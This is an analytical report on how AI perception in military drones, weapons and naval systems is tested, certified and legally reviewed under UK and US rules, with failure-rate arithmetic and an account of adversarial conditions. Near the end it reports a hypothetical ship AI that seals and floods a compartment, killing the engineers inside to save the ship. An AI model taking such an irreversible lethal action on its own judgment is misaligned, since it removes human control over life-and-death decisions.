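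The September guidebook recommends task-based certification for autonomous systems. This is similar to how armies certify new soldiers, by testing one skill at a time and gradually allowing them to do more.

The test team begins with the tasks the mission requires and breaks each into smaller ones. For a drone, "find military trucks" might become finding a vehicle, classifying it, tracking it and reporting its position. The team sets measurable standards, such as accuracy and time to completion, and tests the system in realistic scenarios. The team certifies the system only for the tasks it performs well enough, and tests it on more tasks as it improves.

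The next table shows how this could work for the drone. The figures are illustrative, and the error limits come from the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence.

| Task | Independent trials, none failed | Error limit supported | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell trucks from buses on a clear day | 299 | 1% | Certified |
| Tell trucks from buses in light haze | 59 | 5% | Certified only if an operator checks every report |
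| Tell trucks from buses in fog | 10 | 26% | Withheld |

The certificate lets a commander use the drone on clear days without waiting for hundreds of tests in fog. It also states its limits in terms an operator can understand, unlike an average accuracy figure.

The team has to test the complete task as well as certify each smaller task. If the drone succeeds at each of its four steps 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes the whole task only 81% of the time. As with the taxi, a person or a system also has to recognise when haze has become fog.

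A test on a clear day supports fewer conclusions about a detector than about a soldier. People share broadly similar eyesight and common sense, so an examiner who passes a soldier on a clear day can assume a good deal about how that soldier will cope with haze. A detector with the same score may depend on a detail of the image that haze removes, so its certificates should cover narrower conditions than a soldier's.

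The method is not yet well established either. The guidebook's only further reading on it is a 2014 paper about requirements for information systems. It warns that judging complex tasks can be subjective, and it does not claim that its methods guarantee success.

### The British approach

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, applies to AI throughout the ministry, including systems that recognise objects in surveillance images. If the ministry buys a civilian drone, its staff must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the drone was designed for and those of military use, and then test how far performance falls. For a drone built to inspect power lines in fair weather, the delta might include smoke, camouflage and an enemy who shines lasers at the camera.

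Performance targets must be specific to the operating context, and the confidence that a system meets them must match the risk of failure. Where AI replaces people or older software, an appropriate target may be to perform at least as well as they did overall. However, a new system could meet that target while performing worse in fog if it performs better in clear weather.

JSP 936 also requires separate data for training, for developers' tests and for independent verification. Where possible, the verification data should come from a separate collection effort and include cases inside, on and beyond the boundary of the operating conditions. Dividing one collection into three is a weaker safeguard because all three parts would have the same gaps.

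Who approves a project depends on its ethical risk rating. The organisation running the project can approve minor and moderate risks, while major risks go to a body that oversees the whole ministry. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent under-secretary (a top civil servant) or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. AI that helps to deliver physical force merits special attention.

The rating is based on the risk that remains if all safeguards work as intended. A team that adds a fog monitor to its drone could therefore lower the rating, and with it the level of approval required, before anyone has shown that the monitor recognises fog. An assessor should ask what the rating would be if the monitor failed.

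The ministry describes JSP 936 as an aiming point because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply must understand the risk and plan how to reach compliance.

#### Guidance for military aircraft

The Military Aviation Authority regulates British military flying. Its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, dated 10 October 2025, covers AI that affects an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. A camera system that helps a drone avoid other aircraft is clearly in scope. A detector that only classifies trucks appears to fall outside the notice, although JSP 936 still applies.

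The notice says that testing an AI component in all foreseeable operating conditions is infeasible, as it is for conventional complex software and electronics. It also says that such testing is no substitute for sound development. The Authority therefore does not treat the limits of testing as a reason to reject AI. It expects developers to acknowledge that the component may behave unexpectedly and to design the rest of the aircraft accordingly.

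For early uses of machine learning, the Authority recommends training the model on large, high-quality data sets, then keeping it fixed and using it only within a defined operational design domain. The Authority also recommends making the learned part less critical, for example by adding a safety monitor built by traditional methods. If a camera detector chooses landing sites, a laser sensor with ordinary software could reject the unsafe ones. As with the taxi's fog monitor, this helps only if the laser works well on the sites the detector gets wrong.

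This approach suits flight safety better than target recognition because ordinary software can check whether the ground is flat but cannot easily check whether a vehicle is a bus. The main safeguard against misidentifying a vehicle is usually a person, who may be looking at the same foggy image.

The advice to keep models fixed also seems to conflict with Directive 3000.09, which requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a system with new data. A force can do both by freezing the model during use and replacing it between missions. But each replacement weakens the earlier evidence, and the directive requires further tests to show that critical safety features still work.

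### The legal review of new weapons

Before a new weapon enters service, lawyers consider whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined it, including the United Kingdom, to carry out this review. The United States has not joined but reviews weapons under its own policy. The Department of Defense's general counsel coordinates the legal review of weapons submitted for senior approval. Britain's JSP 936 requires teams to seek legal advice at the start of an AI project and at relevant stages afterwards.

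Lawyers check whether a treaty bans a weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a specific military target. For an autonomous drone, the last question depends heavily on perception. An average error rate could hide poor performance in fog. With separate results for each condition, a lawyer could recommend approving the drone for clear weather only.

The law sets no permitted error rate. An attack can still be unlawful after a favourable review, because commanders must distinguish civilians from military targets, take precautions and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage.

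Software makes it harder to decide when a weapon is new. Directive 3000.09 requires new senior approval if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those in the approved version. Retraining the detector on foggy images might or might not count as a substantial change. If the retraining changed which vehicles the drone attacks, there would be good reason to repeat the legal review as well as the technical tests.

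### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the US administration issued a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also calls for rigorous testing and sets several deadlines:

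- within 90 days, by 3 September, an update of Directive 3000.09, with annual reviews after that;
- also within 90 days, a plan for computing resources that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money;
- within 120 days, by 3 October, standard methods for testing AI in national security, which officials would review before any publication.

It is unclear whether the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, has issued the update, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

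The memorandum requires AI to be robust, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Read literally, this means a detector designed for clear weather would have to maintain some level of performance in fog, whereas the British notice would allow developers to exclude fog. The test methods will matter a great deal because they could specify how far outside its intended conditions a system has to work.

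The memorandum makes the chain of command, rather than external regulators, accountable for AI, according to the introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations. In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems.

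The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. The text is not public, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter describes a future in which AI initiates actions and people monitor it; at present, a person initiates them. It suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also notes serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official responded to the report by saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

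If operators monitored actions instead of approving each one, the detector would have to be more accurate. Suppose an operator who approves each target notices 90% of the detector's mistakes, while one who watches several drones at once stops only 50% in time. Five times as many mistakes would then lead to an attack. To keep the risk the same, the detector would have to make a fifth as many mistakes, and proving that it does would take about five times as many trials.

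In the autumn, Hegseth issued guidance on weapons that shoot down or disable drones. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 10 November that the guidance aims to reform the department's lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding these weapons. Officials could shorten such processes by reusing earlier test data or by granting conditional approvals. Either can be sound if they know which conditions the earlier tests covered.

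### Speed or fuller testing

People also die when approval is delayed. Suppose 20 drones attack a base each month. The existing defence stops half of them, and a new one would stop 80%. Each extra month of testing lets through six drones that the new defence would have stopped. The enemy will also change tactics, so a long test programme may produce strong evidence about drones that are no longer in use.

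But the same base may have friendly aircraft overhead. If testers fly friendly aircraft past the new weapon on 299 separate occasions and it never selects one as a target, they can support an upper limit of about 1% on the chance that it will do so on any one flight. With 100 friendly flights a month, the weapon could still attack one every month. Lowering the limit to one a year would take about 3,600 flights without a mistake. Every copy of the weapon uses the same software, so a weakness at one base probably exists at all of them.

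Limited approval is often a reasonable compromise. The base could use the new weapon immediately in clear weather, keep friendly aircraft out of its range, and retain the old defence for fog. The approval should specify what further evidence the unit must collect, and it should expire on a fixed date if the unit does not collect it. Otherwise, a temporary approval can easily become permanent without anyone completing the tests.

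This works best when the weapon attacks unmanned equipment and the unit can check afterwards what the weapon hit. It is much less suitable for the drone that has to tell trucks from buses. A mistake may kill a busload of people, and if nobody can reach the wreck, the log may still record a successful strike on a truck.

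## Which parts of the automotive argument hold for defence systems

Fog hides a bus from a drone's camera in the same way that it hides a pedestrian from a taxi's, and the zero-failure bound applies equally to both systems. But the automotive argument also relies on six premises about how people use the system, and armed conflict can make all of them false. The premises hold best when the main difficulty comes from nature, as when a drone lands by camera or a ship avoids other traffic, and worst when the system has to recognise a target that an opponent is trying to hide.

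| Premise | Where it largely holds | Where it fails | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions occur with a stable frequency | Transit, navigation, landing | Surveillance and target recognition, if an opponent picks the moment | A limit in the worst plausible condition |
| The operator can keep to the ODD | Peacetime transit, planned landings, mine-hunting without a deadline | Defence against an attack in fog | Measured performance outside the ODD, and a named person who accepts the risk |
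| Harm is always unintended | Transit, navigation, landing, mine-hunting | Weapons, and surveillance that selects targets | Separate limits for wrong attacks and missed targets |
| A safe stop exists | Slow boats, mine-hunting craft, most landings | Vehicles under fire, weapons close to their target | Ranked fallbacks, each with its own evidence |
| A large fleet supplies data | Some mass-produced drones, in good weather | Small fleets, new theatres of war | Trials aimed at weak conditions; data shared by allies |
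| Organisations report and share incidents | Accidents in peacetime | Combat | Confidential reports to an independent body |

### When an opponent chooses the weather

The taxi company could give fog a small budget because fog made up only 0.1% of its operating hours. Weather records can support such a figure for a taxi, an airfield or a shipping route, but not for a defence system whose opponent may wait for fog because the system performs badly in it.

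Both sides in Ukraine have used fog in this way. *The fog of war* (Lister, Vlasova and Gak, 2025) cites a report by the monitoring website DeepState that Russian troops built a pontoon across the Vovcha river in low visibility and got at least ten vehicles over it. Ukrainian troops used fog to raid parts of Pokrovsk. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* cites a high-ranking Ukrainian officer who said that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could infiltrate the town in rain or fog, but no more than 10 in fair weather. The institute considers the weather a contributing but not decisive factor in the Russian advance.

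If rain and fog made up a tenth of the time, and the counts were 35 in bad weather and 10 otherwise, bad weather would account for 28% of the infiltrators. The officer's figures are rough and concern drones that people fly, but they show how much bad weather's share of encounters can differ from its share of the time.

Russian forces attacked in fog again on 13 November 2026. According to Axe in *The Winter Fog Has Arrived. Expect Russian Tanks*, they used tanks and armoured personnel carriers, although drones had made such attacks very rare since 2025. Most small attack drones on both sides have daylight cameras because thermal ones cost more.

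#### The fog example recalculated

Suppose an army fits the taxi's detector to an automated patrol vehicle and keeps the same risk budget. If the opponent prefers to act in fog, the patrols have to go out in fog too, and its share of operating time may rise from 0.1% to 20%. (Fog in 0.1% of all hours is only about nine hours a year, so a rise this large would usually also require a foggier region or season.)

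| | Taxi | Patrol vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Fog's share of operating time | 0.1% | 20% |
| Hazardous misses per fog hour | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Fog's contribution per operating hour | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Compared with fog's part of the budget (10⁻⁸) | Equal | 200 times |
| Compared with the whole budget (10⁻⁷) | One tenth | 20 times |

The detector is as good as before, but its failure rate per fog hour may also rise if it encounters more people. If people appeared 3.5 times as often in fog as the taxi company had assumed, fog's contribution would be 7 × 10⁻⁶, or 70 times the whole budget.

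A weighted average is therefore the wrong target when an opponent controls the weights. If the army instead sets a limit for the worst plausible condition, its claim holds however often the opponent operates in fog rather than clear weather.

Meeting the whole budget of 10⁻⁷ in fog alone would require a rate a hundred times lower than the taxi's. At the taxi's encounter rate, proving it would take about 300,000 encounters. A limit per encounter is more practical, and also more meaningful because the opponent strongly influences how often encounters happen. For example, 299 independent encounters in the worst plausible fog, with nobody missed, would support a limit of 1 in 100. That limit is ten times looser than the taxi's, so the army would have to justify it.

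The new target also changes what engineers should repair. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of people in clear air, 1% in haze and 10% in fog, and these conditions make up 90%, 9% and 1% of encounters. The average miss rate is 0.28%. Halving the misses in clear air would lower it to 0.235%, and halving them in fog would lower it to 0.23%, so the two repairs look almost equally useful. But if an opponent always waits for fog, only the fog repair helps, lowering the miss rate from 10% to 5%.

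Somebody still has to decide which conditions are plausible. Every ordinary camera fails in thick enough fog, so a limit that had to be met in all conceivable fog would rule them all out. The army could require the detector to work down to a visibility of 50 metres, but it would then have to plan for the detector to be blind in thicker fog, since a well-informed opponent would wait for it. Other equipment can be used in those conditions. Axe reports in *The Russians Attacked Under Fog* that the Ukrainian defenders had prepared for the November 2026 fog with drones that could see through it.

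#### Weaknesses that an opponent can repeat

Random testing is also less informative against an opponent. Suppose a detector has a weakness that makes it fail in one out of 2,000 randomly chosen encounters. It has a 22% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. On the road, passing it would be acceptable, because its true failure rate is within the limit of 1 in 1,000. But an opponent who discovers the weakness can try to trigger it in every encounter.

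Test teams need to search deliberately for weaknesses, ideally with people whose job is to defeat the system. The result reflects how hard those people looked and how much they knew. It cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, and it becomes less useful as the opponent learns.

Camouflage, decoys and smoke raise the same problem, and the automotive standards do not deal with it. Borg and colleagues note that SOTIF covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) proposes applying the SOTIF improvement cycle to attacks. Engineers assume that an attacker has compromised some sensors, work out which parts of the system would fail, and change the design. This can show what an attack would do, but not how often attacks will happen, which depends partly on whether they work.

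Mine-hunting is an intermediate case. Whoever laid the mines may have chosen a seabed where mines are hard to find, but they made that choice before the search began. The hunters can return in better conditions with a different sensor.

### Keeping to the limits and stopping safely

A driverless taxi company can keep its vehicles off foggy streets. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that defining a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for, is not enough. Something must also keep the vehicle inside the ODD, and by default the vehicle has to do this itself. In peacetime, armed forces can often keep their systems within such limits. A navy can postpone a mine hunt off its own coast, and an air force can send a drone to an airfield with clear weather. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain,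 2025) reports that most trials of autonomous vessels have relied on case-by-case safety arguments within limited operating conditions.

Civil rules already apply to some defence work. The Society of Maritime Industries, a British trade body, complains that developers of uncrewed naval vessels have had to obtain full commercial certification before sea trials, even in restricted waters. The society considers this disproportionate to the risk of a supervised trial. It objects to the cost and delay but gives no reason to think the civil safety argument is wrong for a vessel in transit.

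In combat, keeping to the ODD may do more harm than leaving it. If surveillance drones stay on the ground in fog, an opponent may cross a river unnoticed. Military rules allow for such choices. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues describe how the Royal Navy assigns risks to "duty holders", who may approve departures from safety rules for military gain. The greater the risk to life, the more senior the duty holder has to be. A commanding officer may break a rule without approval if the breach is justifiable, but is then accountable for it.

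A certificate that only excludes fog is of little help to these people, because it gives them nothing to weigh against the danger of doing without the system. Test teams should therefore measure performance outside the ODD as well. If the detector finds 12 out of 20 people in dense fog, it is far too poor for routine use, but a commander facing an attack may reasonably prefer it to no detector. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) similarly recommends that programmes record every departure from its safety principles in design or operation, with an engineering reason, and that the official responsible for accepting risk approve any risk the departure adds.

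#### What counts as a safe stop

A self-driving taxi can park as a last resort. Some defence systems have similar fallbacks. A mine-hunting craft can break off its search, and a drone can abandon a landing and try again while its fuel lasts. But a truck that stops within range of an opponent's artillery may be in more danger than one that keeps moving.

Suppose an automated supply truck with two soldiers on board enters fog. If it drives on, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it kills a pedestrian. If it halts, there is a 1 in 50 chance that an attack destroys it and kills both soldiers. Halting causes 0.04 expected deaths and driving on causes 0.001, so driving on looks 40 times safer. But driving on moves the risk from the soldiers to people who live beside the road. If nobody is on board, halting puts only the truck and its cargo at risk, and there is much less reason to endanger a pedestrian.

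Removing the crew can therefore make stopping acceptable again. Lloyd's Register's *The critical role of assurance in future navies* describes a related benefit: navies with more expendable craft can undertake risky missions without endangering personnel. This works only if commanders are willing to lose the craft.

For a weapon, the nearest equivalent to parking a car is holding fire. This protects the passengers if the target is a bus, but it may endanger the soldiers the weapon is defending if the target is an enemy truck. A missile already in flight also needs somewhere harmless to come down. Developers can replace the single safe stop with a ranked list of fallbacks, such as asking an operator, breaking off the attack, returning to base and landing in a chosen area. They need separate evidence that each fallback works, including when the opponent jams the radio link.

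### When harm is the purpose

Every collision between a taxi and a pedestrian is a failure, but a weapon is meant to cause harm, so its developers need a different definition of failure. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines an accident with an autonomous weapon as harm to people whom nobody intended to harm, or harm at an unintended time or place.

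Under this definition, the weapon must find an object and classify it correctly, and an attack on the object must still be justified when the weapon arrives. A truck that carried ammunition in the morning may carry refugees in the afternoon and may look the same on camera. UNIDIR gives the related example of a weapon that moves from an area where it may attack any unidentified moving vehicle to one where an ambulance or a bus full of civilians is present.

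The mix of vehicles can matter more than the detector's accuracy. Suppose a drone correctly identifies 95% of military trucks and mistakes 1% of buses for trucks. On a road near the front with equal numbers of both, about 1% of the vehicles it identifies as trucks are buses. In a town with 99 buses for every truck, the figure is 51%. With the same error rates, a drone that attacked everything it classified as a truck would hit more buses than trucks in the town.

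The force needs one limit for attacks on protected people and objects and another for missed targets, because a single miss rate doesn't cover both errors. It also has to check the limit on wrong attacks against the mix of vehicles expected in each area. Tightening either limit usually makes the other harder to meet. Too much caution mostly makes the taxi brake suddenly, but in the weapon it may lead to the deaths of the soldiers it defends. Engineers can measure both error rates but have no technical basis for deciding how much of one to accept to reduce the other.

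Surveillance avoids this problem only when its output does not lead directly to an attack. UNIDIR warns that definitions of autonomous weapons may be too narrow if software is closely involved in selecting targets before launch. An unarmed detector that marks trucks on a map could then contribute to an accident.

A ship's own safety system could also cause harm deliberately. Spayne and colleagues imagine an AI that detects a fire near a leaking fuel valve. It calculates that the engineers in the compartment cannot put out the fire or escape before it spreads, so it seals the compartment and floods it with a gas that removes the oxygen, which kills the engineers but saves the ship. Because the system detected everyone correctly, a limit on how many people it may fail to detect would not cover these deaths. The navy would have to decide beforehand whether software may make such a choice.

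### Small fleets and unreported incidents

In 2016, UNIDIR noted that Google's self-driving cars had covered more than two million kilometres on real roads, and found it hard to imagine autonomous weapons being tested as much. The difference has since grown, as Waymo's taxis now drive about two million miles every week.

Ten mine-hunting craft working 500 hours each would collect 5,000 hours a year. With no failures, this would support an upper limit of only about 6 failures per 10,000 hours. The navy can learn more per hour by laying dummy mines. If the craft find all of 299 dummies, spread over enough bays and days to count as independent trials, this supports an upper limit of about 1% on the miss rate for seabeds like those in the test.

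The Royal Navy is buying equipment of this kind. ASDNews' *Thales Secures Major Contract to Transform Royal Navy Mine* (2025) describes Mi-Map, software that uses machine learning to recognise possible mines and filter the raw data for operators. The announcement gives no error rate to support its promise of superior accuracy. The most important figure would be the share of real mines that the filter removes, since an operator may never look at the discarded data.

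Some military fleets are very large. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 15, 2025* (2025), Ukraine has based its defence on a "wall of drones" because it had few alternatives, and these drones cannot function effectively in fog and rain. Such a fleet would record mostly in weather in which its drones fly well, and least in the conditions in which the opponent prefers to attack. Collecting more recordings this way would add little data on those conditions. Forces need to plan trials for them, and allies can pool the results if their sensors are similar.

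#### Learning from incidents

A public agency can compare crashes from several car makers, but armed forces have a good reason to keep some failures secret, because an opponent who knew the conditions in which a detector fails would also know when to attack. Armed forces can misuse this reason to hide embarrassing mistakes. Radio silence can also prevent reporting. UNIDIR gives the example of a commander who values surprise more than an operator's ability to monitor an autonomous weapon and shut it down.

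Missing reports weaken the statistics. Suppose a weapon completes 3,000 missions and nobody reports a wrongly chosen target. This supports an upper limit of 1 such mistake per 1,000 missions if units report every mistake, but only 1 per 200 if they report one in five. The reporting rate is itself hard to estimate, because nobody counts the incidents that units do not report. A force could check it by comparing a sample of mission recordings with the reports on those missions.

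Militaries can still learn from accidents despite secrecy. The British government published a detailed review of the Nimrod accident that criticised its own Ministry of Defence. For combat incidents, an independent investigator with security clearance could collect reports from all services and publish totals without describing particular weaknesses. Public accountability would still be weaker than for the taxi, since outsiders could not check the details.

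### Three attempts to adapt the civil methods

Engineers and researchers have tried to apply parts of the civil argument to defence. Three British efforts cover the detector, the division of responsibility and the safety case, but there is little published evidence that any of them works.

#### Naval cameras

*Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) describes a framework for machine learning in naval cameras and related sensors. Murali, a safety engineer at the defence company Thales, presented it in April 2026. The framework follows AMLAS for the learned component, and adds STPA to find hazards from malfunctions and SOTIF to find hazards from use in unsuitable environments. Its requirements become stricter as people move from approving each action to supervising the system, and stricter again if their role shrinks further.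 The design also includes health monitoring and watchdogs, which check whether other parts of the system are still running.

The combination is sensible, since AMLAS alone does not determine which errors are dangerous for the whole ship. But the boundaries drawn between the methods look too sharp. SOTIF also covers poor performance in the environment the system was designed for, and STPA can find dangerous interactions in which nothing malfunctions. If the navy searched for functional insufficiencies only in unsuitable environments, it could overlook a detector that sometimes misses small boats in ordinary daylight.

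The conference summary reports no trial results, so it gives no evidence on whether the framework finds hazards that other methods miss. Barker and colleagues argue that AMLAS is still evolving and does not yet suit the highest levels of assurance, which greater autonomy would demand. They propose extending IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, with a 2024 technical report on AI. According to that report, existing standards alone are not enough for some learned components, such as perception modules, and it describes additional methods for them. Barker and colleagues illustrate the approach with a collision-avoidance system, for which the civil premises mostly hold.

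In a separate paper, Thales (August 2026) argues that the data, monitoring, human oversight and procedures around a model matter more than the model itself. The company sells such systems, so it has an interest in this view. Still, it acknowledges that defence has seen many promising demonstrations and must next turn them into assured capability.

#### A weapon that operates itself

British forces normally divide safety between equipment and people. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2025), in *Operating itself safely*, use the example of a handgun: certificates for its design, calibration and maintenance show that the gun is "safe to operate", and training shows that the soldier can "operate safely". If software in the weapon decides when to fire, the two assessments overlap. The organisation that certifies equipment is not used to assessing judgement, and the one that trains soldiers has no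 experience of checking training data.

Spayne and colleagues propose a third certificate, for a weapon that is "safe to operate itself safely". Assurance would cover eight layers, from individual computations and training data to the operating environment and the effects on local communities. Before development begins, the buyer would have to answer questions including whether the system needs autonomy at all. The weapon would then receive only interim accreditation for a particular environment. Full accreditation would follow extensive use with consistently safe results, and the authorities could withdraw it at any time.

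The proposal fills a gap in responsibility, but it does not specify how much safe use is enough. A thousand hours without an accident would show only that the accident rate is probably below about 3 per 1,000 hours. Past performance is also weaker evidence if the opponent changes tactics, which is a reason to link accreditation to an opponent's known methods as well as to a place. Some of the layers look impractical for a large neural network. The proposal calls for assuring every computation "where reasonably practicable", but complex systems typically contain billions of computations.

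Spayne and colleagues interviewed 20 people from the ministry and industry and found that most confused automation with autonomy, despite knowing individual weapons in detail. The 2024 conference paper calls the model hypothetical, while the project's web page, Cranfield University's *Safe to operate itself safely*, describes it as being tested in workshops before final publication. The conference paper concludes that buying systems meant to be autonomous as a rule, rather than as an exception, is not viable at present.

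#### Templates for a safety case

The British consultancy Adelard wrote a set of safety-case templates for Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory. The templates (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) cover requirements, hazard analysis, a learned sensor, a safety monitor and later changes to the system. The monitor has three guards, one each for the environment, the system's health and the system's behaviour. In the taxi, the fog monitor would be an environmental guard.

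The templates are useful mainly because they include defeaters, the recorded objections that Assurance 2.0 also uses. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish between reasons to believe that a claim is false and reasons to doubt the support for it. Suppose the claim is that a drone mistakes at most 1% of buses for trucks in fog. A recording of it mistaking 5 out of 50 buses would be a reason to believe the claim is false. Learning that engineers had filmed all the buses on one morning would only weaken the support for the claim. For a military system, users could add the objection that the opponent had learned which conditions the testers used.

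However, objections are not expressed as numbers. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating overall confidence as very much a research topic, and expect many users to rely on qualitative judgement. Two assessors could therefore agree on every objection and still disagree about whether to approve the drone.

Bloomfield and colleagues tried out elements of the templates in two workshops with staff from the ministry and Dstl and outside experts from the United States and Germany. They intend the templates to structure discussion rather than to be filled in like a form. Workshops can show whether experts find an argument clear and complete, but finding out whether it prevents accidents would require using it on real projects and recording what went wrong afterwards.

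### Whether accidents are inevitable

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that no weapon has a single level of reliability, so reliability should be judged for a particular user and task. A rifle that seldom jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert, and a trained marine who keeps sand out of it will get better results than a novice. Critics often argue that autonomous weapons are too unreliable to distinguish soldiers from civilians. On the paper's view, evidence of poor reliability can rule out particular uses of these weapons but cannot support a conclusion about all of them.

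The article separates unreliable behaviour from what it calls predictable misbehaviour. A missile that homes in on radar typically flies towards the strongest radio source in its search area, whether military or civilian. If it hits a civilian transmitter, the missile has worked as expected, and whoever used it in the wrong place is at fault.

This argument fits the evidence on machine vision well in one respect, since average detection rates hide large differences between conditions. But the missile is a favourable example because its rule is simple enough for a user to learn. Nobody can write an equally simple rule for when a neural network will mistake a bus for a truck. The article argues that dogs and human soldiers are also opaque and can still be highly reliable. That is true, but people have long experience of how dogs and soldiers fail. A new detector may fail on inputs that look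 easy to its operator, and every copy may fail in the same way.

UNIDIR is more pessimistic. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways operators do not see. Tight coupling leaves no slack between the parts, so a small failure spreads before anyone can respond. UNIDIR expects autonomous weapons to have both properties. It adds that the opponent is "actively conspiring against success", and that safety always competes with other military aims.

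Common safeguards may not help much. Backup systems add parts that can interact unexpectedly, and they can encourage operators to take more risks. UNIDIR also doubts that a human supervisor is a sufficient safeguard, since people tend to trust automated advice and may have to intervene in a situation they have not been following. But it credits individuals' intuition with preventing the use of nuclear weapons on more than one occasion.

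The opposing theory holds that well-run organisations can operate hazardous technology very safely. UNIDIR accepts that aircraft-carrier crews and air traffic controllers have fewer accidents than one would expect. Its counterexamples, including Chernobyl and the loss of two space shuttles, show that careful organisations can still suffer disasters, but not how often. "Inevitable" also covers a wide range of accident rates. If 1,000 weapons each operate for 1,000 hours a year, the fleet would have ten accidents a year at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, but about one a century at 10⁻⁸.

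The two positions therefore conflict less than they appear to. A weapon can be reliable enough for one task and still have accidents, and tight coupling depends on the task. A mine-hunting craft moves slowly, and its operators can re-examine a sonar image before anyone acts on it. Operators of a weapon that must shoot down fast drones have almost no time for a second look. UNIDIR's reasoning implies that the anti-drone weapon should be much more prone to uncontrollable accidents.

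UNIDIR and *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* disagree more clearly about who has to prove what. UNIDIR discusses a ban or moratorium, technical standards with independent verification, and at least adding accidents to the international talks. It argues that a ban would be effective only if those who want to introduce such weapons had to show that the weapons are safe. *Reliability Standards* would use evidence about each task and user to decide where commanders may use a weapon. That approach requires a force to know its context, including how the opponent's systems will behave.

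Interactions between opposing weapons are the hardest part of a defence system's operating context to test. UNIDIR refers to "flash crashes", in which automated trading programs react to one another faster than people can intervene, and reports concern that autonomous weapons could interact similarly. A stock exchange can examine its records and change its rules, but neither side in a conflict will lend the other its weapons for a joint test. A force can find some of these interactions by setting its own systems against each other in exercises, but it cannot include software it has never seen.
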